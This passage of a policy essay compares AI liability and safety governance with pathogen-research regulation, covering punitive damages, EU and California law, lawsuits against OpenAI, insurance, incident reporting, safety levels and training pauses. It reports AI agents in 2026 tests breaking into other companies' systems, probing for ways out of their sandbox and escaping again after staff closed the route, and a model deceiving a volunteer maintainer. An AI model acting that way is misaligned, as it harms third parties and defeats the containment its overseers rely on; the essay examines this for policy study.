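| *EA* | The average of that measure over all the claims | 0.5 |

The last two terms are elasticities. If precautions that halve the expected harm from break-ins also halve the chance of disaster, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the chance of disaster by only 10%, it is 0.2. The purpose is to give more money to claimants whose accidents are the best warning of disaster.

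The payroll company suffered a fifth of the total harm, and its elasticity is twice the average. Its punitive damages are therefore $10 million × 0.2 × 2, or $4 million, and it receives $5 million in all. The other claimants share the remaining $6 million of punitive damages. The developer pays $15 million in total, equal to the $5 million of harm that courts can compensate plus the $10 million they cannot.

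The developer would then have a reason to reduce both kinds of risk. A filter that halved small break-ins but left the chance of disaster unchanged would save the developer $2.5 million in compensation and nothing in punitive damages. Stronger isolation that halved the chance of disaster would save it $5 million, even if the small break-ins continued.

Punitive damages are easy to calculate once someone has estimated the chance of disaster. If an expert witness persuaded the jury that the chance was 1 in 100,000, the payroll company's punitive damages would rise to $40 million. Weil suggests using tests to estimate how likely a model is to be capable of a particular disaster, and how likely it would be to cause one if it could. The estimates would depend on which disasters the testers had thought of. Lipsitch's and Fouchier's risk estimates differed by a factor of at least three million,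 even though they concerned a much better understood danger.

A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, replies that any programme to reduce AI risk depends at least implicitly on an estimate of this kind. That is true of regulation, so guesswork alone is not a reason to prefer regulation to liability. But a regulator can revise a safety standard as evidence improves, while a jury has to set one amount and order one company to pay it.

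Current law is also an obstacle. US courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks a legislature is more likely than a court to make these changes. A statute would still have to satisfy the Constitution, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would do so. The payroll company's $4 million would pass that test, but the $40 million would not.

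The proposal also depends on small accidents happening before large ones. Weil accepts that it would not work well if developers expected few such warnings. It could even encourage a developer to prevent or hide small accidents without reducing the larger danger. The developer would be tempted to hide them because, under this formula, it would pay five times as much if the payroll company discovered the break-in as it would under ordinary compensation.

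### A model that was never sold

Product liability often does not require proof of carelessness, but in the United States it applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, and Ramakrishnan lists internal use among the limits on the reach of product liability. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale, but OpenAI was testing it without the protections that customers receive, so the claimant would have to argue that it was still the same product.

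The European Union has revised its product liability rules to cover software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, so it does not apply to the models that caused the incidents in July.

The directive may cover an unreleased model. "Putting into service" means the first use of a product in the EU, in the course of business, before anyone has placed it on the market. Read literally, this could cover a developer in Dublin testing its own new model. A test in San Francisco would be harder to include, even if the model broke into a computer in Paris, because the developer had first used the model outside the EU. No court has yet ruled on either situation.

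The payroll company would lose in any case, because only individuals can claim under the directive. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not property or data that people use only for their work. An employee could claim for family photographs that the model destroyed. The employee would also get some help with the evidence, because courts can order a manufacturer to disclose documents, and they presume a defect when an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. This is similar to Ramakrishnan's second proposal.

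The AI liability directive, a separate law that the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have been more useful to businesses. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. If an American model enters a European business's computers, the business must therefore rely on the ordinary law of whichever country has jurisdiction.

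### California's rule and a federal draft

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). This would stop the payroll company's opponent from blaming the model as an independent wrongdoer, as laboratories blamed the anthrax killer.

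AB 316 does not create a new right to compensation. A claimant still has to prove every part of a negligence claim, or the knowledge required under a hacking law. The developer can still argue that its conduct did not cause the loss or that someone else shares the blame.

A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The payroll company's situation fits that description almost exactly, and the company would not need to prove that anyone intended the break-in. Like Farquhar and colleagues' proposal for laboratories, such a law would need to state which losses it covered, because a rule limited to physical harm would not help most victims of hacking. The bill is only a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and most of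 its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### What insurers will pay for

The payroll company might recover much of its loss without suing anyone. Cyber insurance commonly pays for investigators, data recovery and lost income after a break-in, whoever caused it. The insurer can then usually pursue the developer in its customer's place. An insurer that expects many similar losses has more reason than a small company to pay for a test case.

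Insurance is harder for developers to buy. Ordinary business liability policies mainly cover injury and damage to physical property, so they may not cover claims over stolen data. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, were asking US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion.

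Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025 the company Armilla launched one through Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. That suits a business whose chatbot starts giving customers wrong answers. It suits a dangerous-capability test less well, because nobody knows beforehand what performance to expect from the model.

The largest developers have some insurance of their own. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. $300 million would cover the payroll company's claim 300 times over, but only 0.003% of the $10 trillion disaster in the example. Insurance would not cover Weil's punitive damages in California, where the law does not allow companies to insure against them.

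Weil would make liability insurance compulsory for training and releasing advanced models, with more cover required as a model's dangerous capabilities increased. A developer could go ahead only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy. The Oxford researchers proposed something similar for laboratories, and the price would again be hard to set. But AI developers produce test results and incident records that an insurer could study, and they have far more money for premiums than a virology department.

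### Who has sued OpenAI

The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack came from an outsider, LASST, the non-profit that had tried to influence the EcoHealth cases. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

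LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" somebody else's access. That wording suits an AI agent better than the federal Act's does, but LASST still has to prove knowledge. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges OpenAI's staff had actual knowledge or were wilfully blind. LASST also relies on OpenAI's decisions to switch off safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

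Because nobody hacked LASST, it is suing under a state law against unfair business practices and must show a loss of its own. Bot Mutiny reports LASST's claim that staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief officials and the public about the attack. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one has some chance. A court could still decide that explaining AI incidents is part of LASST's normal work and therefore doesn't count as a loss.

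LASST is seeking a court order, not damages, that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, either directly or through its agents. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, hopes the order would make the whole industry change how it develops models. The word "knowingly" could limit the order's effect, since OpenAI would say it did not know about the July attack until it was over. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

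Whitmer said that LASST acted because Hugging Face had not, and cited "structural reasons" for that without specifying them. One possible reason is that the AI industry is small and its companies depend on one another. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer when the attack happened. Western virologists had kept quiet about the 1977 flu for a comparable reason. A company that has already rebuilt its systems might lose more in business by suing than it could win.

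State governments have less to lose, and at least three have investigated OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August (Gold 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general also issued a subpoena (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). By November, Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year earlier, had opened its own investigation (Baker 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

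California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of knowingly testing a dangerous product without proper oversight and misleading the public about it, according to *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026). Bonta compared the company's conduct to a public nuisance. Unlike the families who sued EcoHealth, a public official does not have to show a special injury. OpenAI replied that California had singled it out for problems that other major AI companies also face.

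Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay penalties for money it made from the riskiest parts of its business. Penalties in a case brought by the state normally go to the government, so Hugging Face would probably still have to pay for its own investigators.

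## 2023 to 2026: which lessons from pathogen research apply to AI

The lawsuits against OpenAI came only after models had broken into other companies' systems. For half a century, pathogen research has had rules meant to prevent harm, and several writers have asked which ones AI developers should copy.

### The argument from analogy

Some argue that similar rules should apply to flu researchers and AI developers, because both create a hazard in order to understand it and expose people who never agreed to take part.

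In 2024, Roberts compared gain-of-function research with AI red teaming in *Analogous Risks and Lessons for AI Model Red Teaming*, written for a course on AI governance. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses and unknown abilities. Roberts, who came from bioethics and global health policy, was intrigued that governments heavily regulated gain-of-function research while red teaming received only encouragement.

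The break-ins of July 2026 brought the comparison to a wider audience. Joe Borelli, a consultant and former minority leader of the New York City Council, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) that AI had already experienced its own "lab leaks". He wanted the government to require incident reports, but thought a ban like the one on pathogen experiments would be too extreme. He also treated it as settled that risky research caused the COVID-19 pandemic, which nobody has established. The comparison is valid without that claim, because there are many proven cases of pathogens escaping from laboratories.

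Others think pathogen research is a special case. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a spring 2025 essay in The New Atlantis, argues that the research itself puts the whole population at risk, whatever anyone later does with the results, whereas a drug trial endangers volunteers who have consented. This was a good reason to treat virology separately in 2025, but it is weaker now that an AI test, rather than a product, has harmed Hugging Face. The harms still differ enormously in scale. Companies lost passwords, code and some records in the worst known AI escapes, while an escaped flu virus could kill millions of people.

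Some of the resistance to restricting AI is political. When the White House announced its agreement with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Restricting AI also means giving up more than restricting pathogen research does, because capable AI models are popular products, while hardly anyone outside research has a use for a flu virus that spreads between ferrets.

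Gain-of-function research creates a hazard in order to study it, which is only partly true of AI research. Fouchier's airborne virus would not have existed without his experiment, so cancelling the experiment would have prevented the danger. AI developers build powerful models mainly to sell them. If a developer cancels a dangerous-capability test, the model still exists, and the public may get it untested. The parallel is closest when developers make a model more dangerous than the product they sell, either by removing its refusals or by training it to be persistent, as OpenAI did with its research model. The analogy therefore supports strict rules for running these tests much more than it supports stopping them.

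### Copies, logs, money and independent action

An escaped virus needs hosts to copy itself, and an outbreak can die out, as the SARS outbreak in Beijing did. A stolen AI model needs only computers. Laboratories can discover a missing vial by checking their inventory, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. No developer reported that a model itself got out in July 2026. The models attacked other systems while running on the testers' computers, so the testers could stop them by ending the test. Ending the test would not be enough if somebody stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

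Logs make AI accidents easier to trace than laboratory accidents. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 break-in seven months later by searching old records, but virologists cannot find an unnoticed infection this way. Rules that depend on finding and reporting accidents could therefore work better for AI than they have for laboratories.

The leading AI developers are also rich private companies. The US government has controlled most pathogen research through conditions on grants, which have little effect on companies that do not need grants. But these companies can afford good monitoring and have far more to lose from a fine than a virology department.

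Pathogen research offers the least help with hazards that can act on their own. OpenAI's agents looked for ways out of their isolation, as a virus does not, and got out again after staff had closed the known route. An engineer who tests an air filter can expect it to work equally well on next year's viruses, but a sandbox that holds one model may not hold a more capable one. This difference helps in one respect, because developers can train a model to refuse, and a few of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack. Relying on such refusals would be unwise in a test that deliberately weakens them.

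### Reporting accidents and near misses

Lists of laboratory accidents are incomplete, partly because they depend on laboratories reporting their own mistakes. The United States gets its best records from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. Laboratories must register and pass an inspection, and the FBI runs background checks on people who will have access. Inspectors return at least every three years and often make unannounced visits in between.

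Registered laboratories must report any theft, loss or release immediately. A release includes a worker's exposure inside the laboratory, so the reports include many near misses. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 lists 230 registered organisations, 196 inspections, nine losses and 273 releases, none of which made anyone ill. That is about three times as many releases as in an average year from 2004 to 2010, though laboratories may simply have become better at reporting them.

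*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed the program as a partial model for AI. The study drew on published records and interviews with three former CDC officials, and concluded that the program had probably made research safer. By 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, the program had suspended or withdrawn ten registrations. Between 2014 and 2021 it considered 20 experiments of kinds that need special permission, such as making a pathogen drug-resistant, and refused eight. These figures show that the program stopped some risky work, but not how many accidents it prevented.

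AI developers have no comparable duty to report near misses. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophes. Google could therefore decide that its models' break-ins did not warrant an announcement, while a laboratory that lost a vial of anthrax would have to report the loss. GovAI has proposed a central registry of incidents and near misses in biological research that uses AI, building on the Select Agent Program's reports. A similar registry could cover tests of the AI models themselves.

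The main objection is the one Ramakrishnan raised about liability, that developers may stop looking for accidents if finding them brings trouble. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep and search their logs, and by punishing concealment more heavily than accidents. Someone outside the company would also need to be able to check that it complies.

Outside evaluators began to do some of that checking in late 2026. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

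Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such arrangements have much force. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared METR's role to that of bank regulators, but Karpf points out that banks listen to regulators because the government can punish them. This is a fair criticism of invited evaluators, though they can still expose a problem that a company would prefer to hide. Amodei has since called for a law requiring evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes mandatory risk assessments and outside testing.

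The Select Agent Program uses government inspectors and does not appear to delegate inspections to outsiders. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think federal inspectors could do a similar job for AI if they were well trained and had outside advice, but they warn that governments have struggled to hire AI experts. Britain has hired some for its AI Security Institute, although the institute's accident shows that expertise alone does not prevent accidents.

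### Rules for private developers

Since 1976 the main American rules on altering pathogens have applied only to institutions that take federal money, and the ban of July 2026 has the same limit. The Select Agent Program also covers private laboratories. In 2024, 17% of its registered organisations were companies and 5% were private non-profits, about 50 organisations in total.

For AI, the White House has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It contained no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in early December, which appear in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

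| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for those controls into effect, and try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

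The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet the 31 December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor has not yet examined anything.

Legislation could bind every developer. The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model and create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. Anderson-Samways and Acharya argue that an AI licence, like the Select Agent Program, should cover research and development, but only high-risk work.

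Licensing can be slow. A former CDC official told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that one of her researchers faced a year's wait to register, and the program approved one application in 2024 that dated from 2019. A new AI model may be out of date within a year, so a similar wait would work almost like a ban, and developers in China would not face it. A law covering only the most capable models would reduce the delay, since few companies train them. Congress could also set a time limit, like the 90 days that the July 2026 research policy normally allows for reviewing an experiment.

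The accord's supporters can reasonably say that six companies agreed to dates within ten weeks, while Congress has passed none of the bills. But a company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

### Lists and outcomes

The Select Agent Program regulates a list of agents already known to be dangerous, so it can miss a new pathogen engineered from an unlisted one. The New Atlantis explains why other simple definitions also fail. A rule based on gain-of-function techniques would miss an accident during an experiment meant to weaken a dangerous virus. A rule based on intent would have missed two Australian researchers who, in the early 2000s, accidentally made mousepox more lethal while trying to make a contraceptive for mice.

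The 2014 funding pause covered work on SARS-like viruses, but the best-known example, EcoHealth's coronavirus project, continued throughout. Ralph Baric, one of the project's lead researchers, suggested that it fell outside the pause because the virus had already adapted to human receptors, the molecules it attaches to on human cells.

Canada regulates pathogen research using both a list of pathogens and a judgement about possible outcomes. Anyone doing potentially dangerous pathogen research there needs a licence, even for a newly engineered microbe, and must assess the risks and plan how to control them. Stricter rules apply to listed pathogens. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend a similar combination for AI.

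In AI, the closest equivalent to a list is a rule based on something easy to check, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This rule would miss a smaller model that was unusually good at hacking and cover a larger one that was bad at it. An outcome rule would instead apply to models that could, for example, break into a well-defended network without human help.

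The answer is hard to know in advance. Anderson-Samways and Acharya warn that experts may disagree so widely about a future model's abilities that regulators could not match their rules to the risk. The problem is also circular, because developers find out whether a model is dangerous by running the kind of test that went wrong in July.

A regulator could require developers to treat a new model as dangerous until a well-contained test showed otherwise. The US biosafety manual takes this approach to unfamiliar microbes closely related to a level 4 agent, which stay at level 4 until there is enough evidence to move them. Some harmless models would then go through expensive tests, but the tests would cost little compared with training the models.

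### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic borrowed the idea of biosafety levels directly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 introduced AI Safety Levels, which tied a model's precautions to its abilities:

- Level 1 was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess.
- Level 2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that gave an attacker little practical help. It included the chatbots of the time.
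- Level 3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could do some things autonomously.
- Anthropic left level 4 to be defined later.

Each of Anthropic's AI safety levels required stronger security and more testing than the one below. Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became more capable than its precautions could handle, until the precautions caught up. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

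In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web later reported. This removed the feature that most resembled a biosafety level. A scientist without a level 4 laboratory cannot work with Ebola at level 3 just because a competitor is about to publish.

Anthropic's competitors had made no promise to wait, so a company that stopped alone might lose its lead without making the world much safer. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down alone. This is a serious objection to a voluntary promise, but it is also a reason to make AI Safety Levels compulsory for everyone. The biosafety manual is officially only advice, yet Select Agent inspectors use checklists based on it and can penalise laboratories that fail them. A government could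 enforce the levels in the same way.

The levels would also need to apply to tests. A laboratory bases its biosafety level partly on what scientists plan to do, so the same microbe may need stricter precautions for a procedure that creates a fine mist. Anthropic's levels mostly describe how to protect a model from theft and release it safely. In July, testers had switched off many of the safeguards meant for release. A test's rating would depend on what the testers had asked the model to do and which safeguards they had removed. The highest level might require testers to prove that the model could not reach the internet, watch it continuously and be ready to stop it.

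### What a pause is for

The US government's 2014 pause in pathogen funding lasted more than three years and did not settle whether the experiments were worth the risk. A shorter stop in the summer of 2014 had a clearer purpose. Flu researchers at the NIH spent about a month of it checking their stored samples.

Anthropic's pause is much shorter than the government's was. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei on the delay's two main purposes, which are to better secure the model's weights and to make the model behave more reliably as its developers intend, known as alignment. He wrote that no incident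 had prompted the delay.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period before using each new leading model to improve later ones, and Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how far each measure would postpone powerful AI. The median estimates come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*:

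| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

A six-week delay sets research back by only a few days because work continues in the meantime with slightly worse models. If the next model would make research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would set research back by about two and a half days. Lifland thinks the estimate for the six-week delay is slightly too low, and calls the estimates for the longer wait highly uncertain.

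Gould and Bostock (2026) reached similar results for the waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. But this is weak confirmation, because they used the AI Futures Project's own model.

Critics think Anthropic is offering far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished training one group of models and would have spent the next six weeks refining them anyway. In response to the general criticism, Amodei says six weeks is a lot when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

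Häggström is right that the delay does very little to postpone dangerous AI. But six weeks could be long enough to fix particular weaknesses in security, just as a month was long enough to check the flu samples. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that companies needed to use any extra time to put in serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. Outsiders will be able to judge Anthropic's delay better if the company says what standard its security had to meet before training could start. METR's staff inside the company would be well placed to check whether its security met that standard.

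A longer pause would need a purpose that one company could not achieve alone. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories say these tools do not yet exist. Governments would need a way to check that a rival had slowed down, and they could start developing one before anyone agreed to pause.

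### Who should decide

According to The New Atlantis, virologists lost public trust partly because they treated governance as a matter for specialists. They argued with their critics for years, but mostly in journals and on government committees, and much of the dispute was about how to calculate risk. At a 2015 workshop, Fouchier responded to Lipsitch's estimates by saying, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". The essay argues that experts can inform a decision about how much danger to accept for the sake of knowledge, but that the decision is moral and political. Most people had never heard of the research before the pandemic, so virologists had little public support when politicians prepared to ban it.

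The New Atlantis argues that science can operate only with the public's permission, especially when it puts the public at risk. It accepts that ordinary citizens lack the expertise to make rules for virology, which is the usual objection.

A stronger reply is that public debate might not have protected the virologists or produced better rules. A pandemic killed millions of people, and many of their relatives blamed a laboratory. An earlier publicity campaign might not have prevented that reaction. Once the subject became political, the government suspended tuberculosis research and missed its own deadline for a new policy. The essay concedes that public deliberation cannot guarantee good policy. Elected officials can decide how much risk is acceptable, but they still need specialists to say which experiments exceed that level.

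AI developers have been more open about the dangers of their work than virologists were before the pandemic. More than a thousand of their employees have signed a public warning, and Amodei publishes long essays on the subject. But the accord and its deadlines came out of talks between the White House and six companies, which did not include Hugging Face. Hearings on the MONITOR Act and the other bills could give companies like Hugging Face, and volunteers like the maintainer whom Mythos 5 deceived, a chance to say which risks they are willing to accept.
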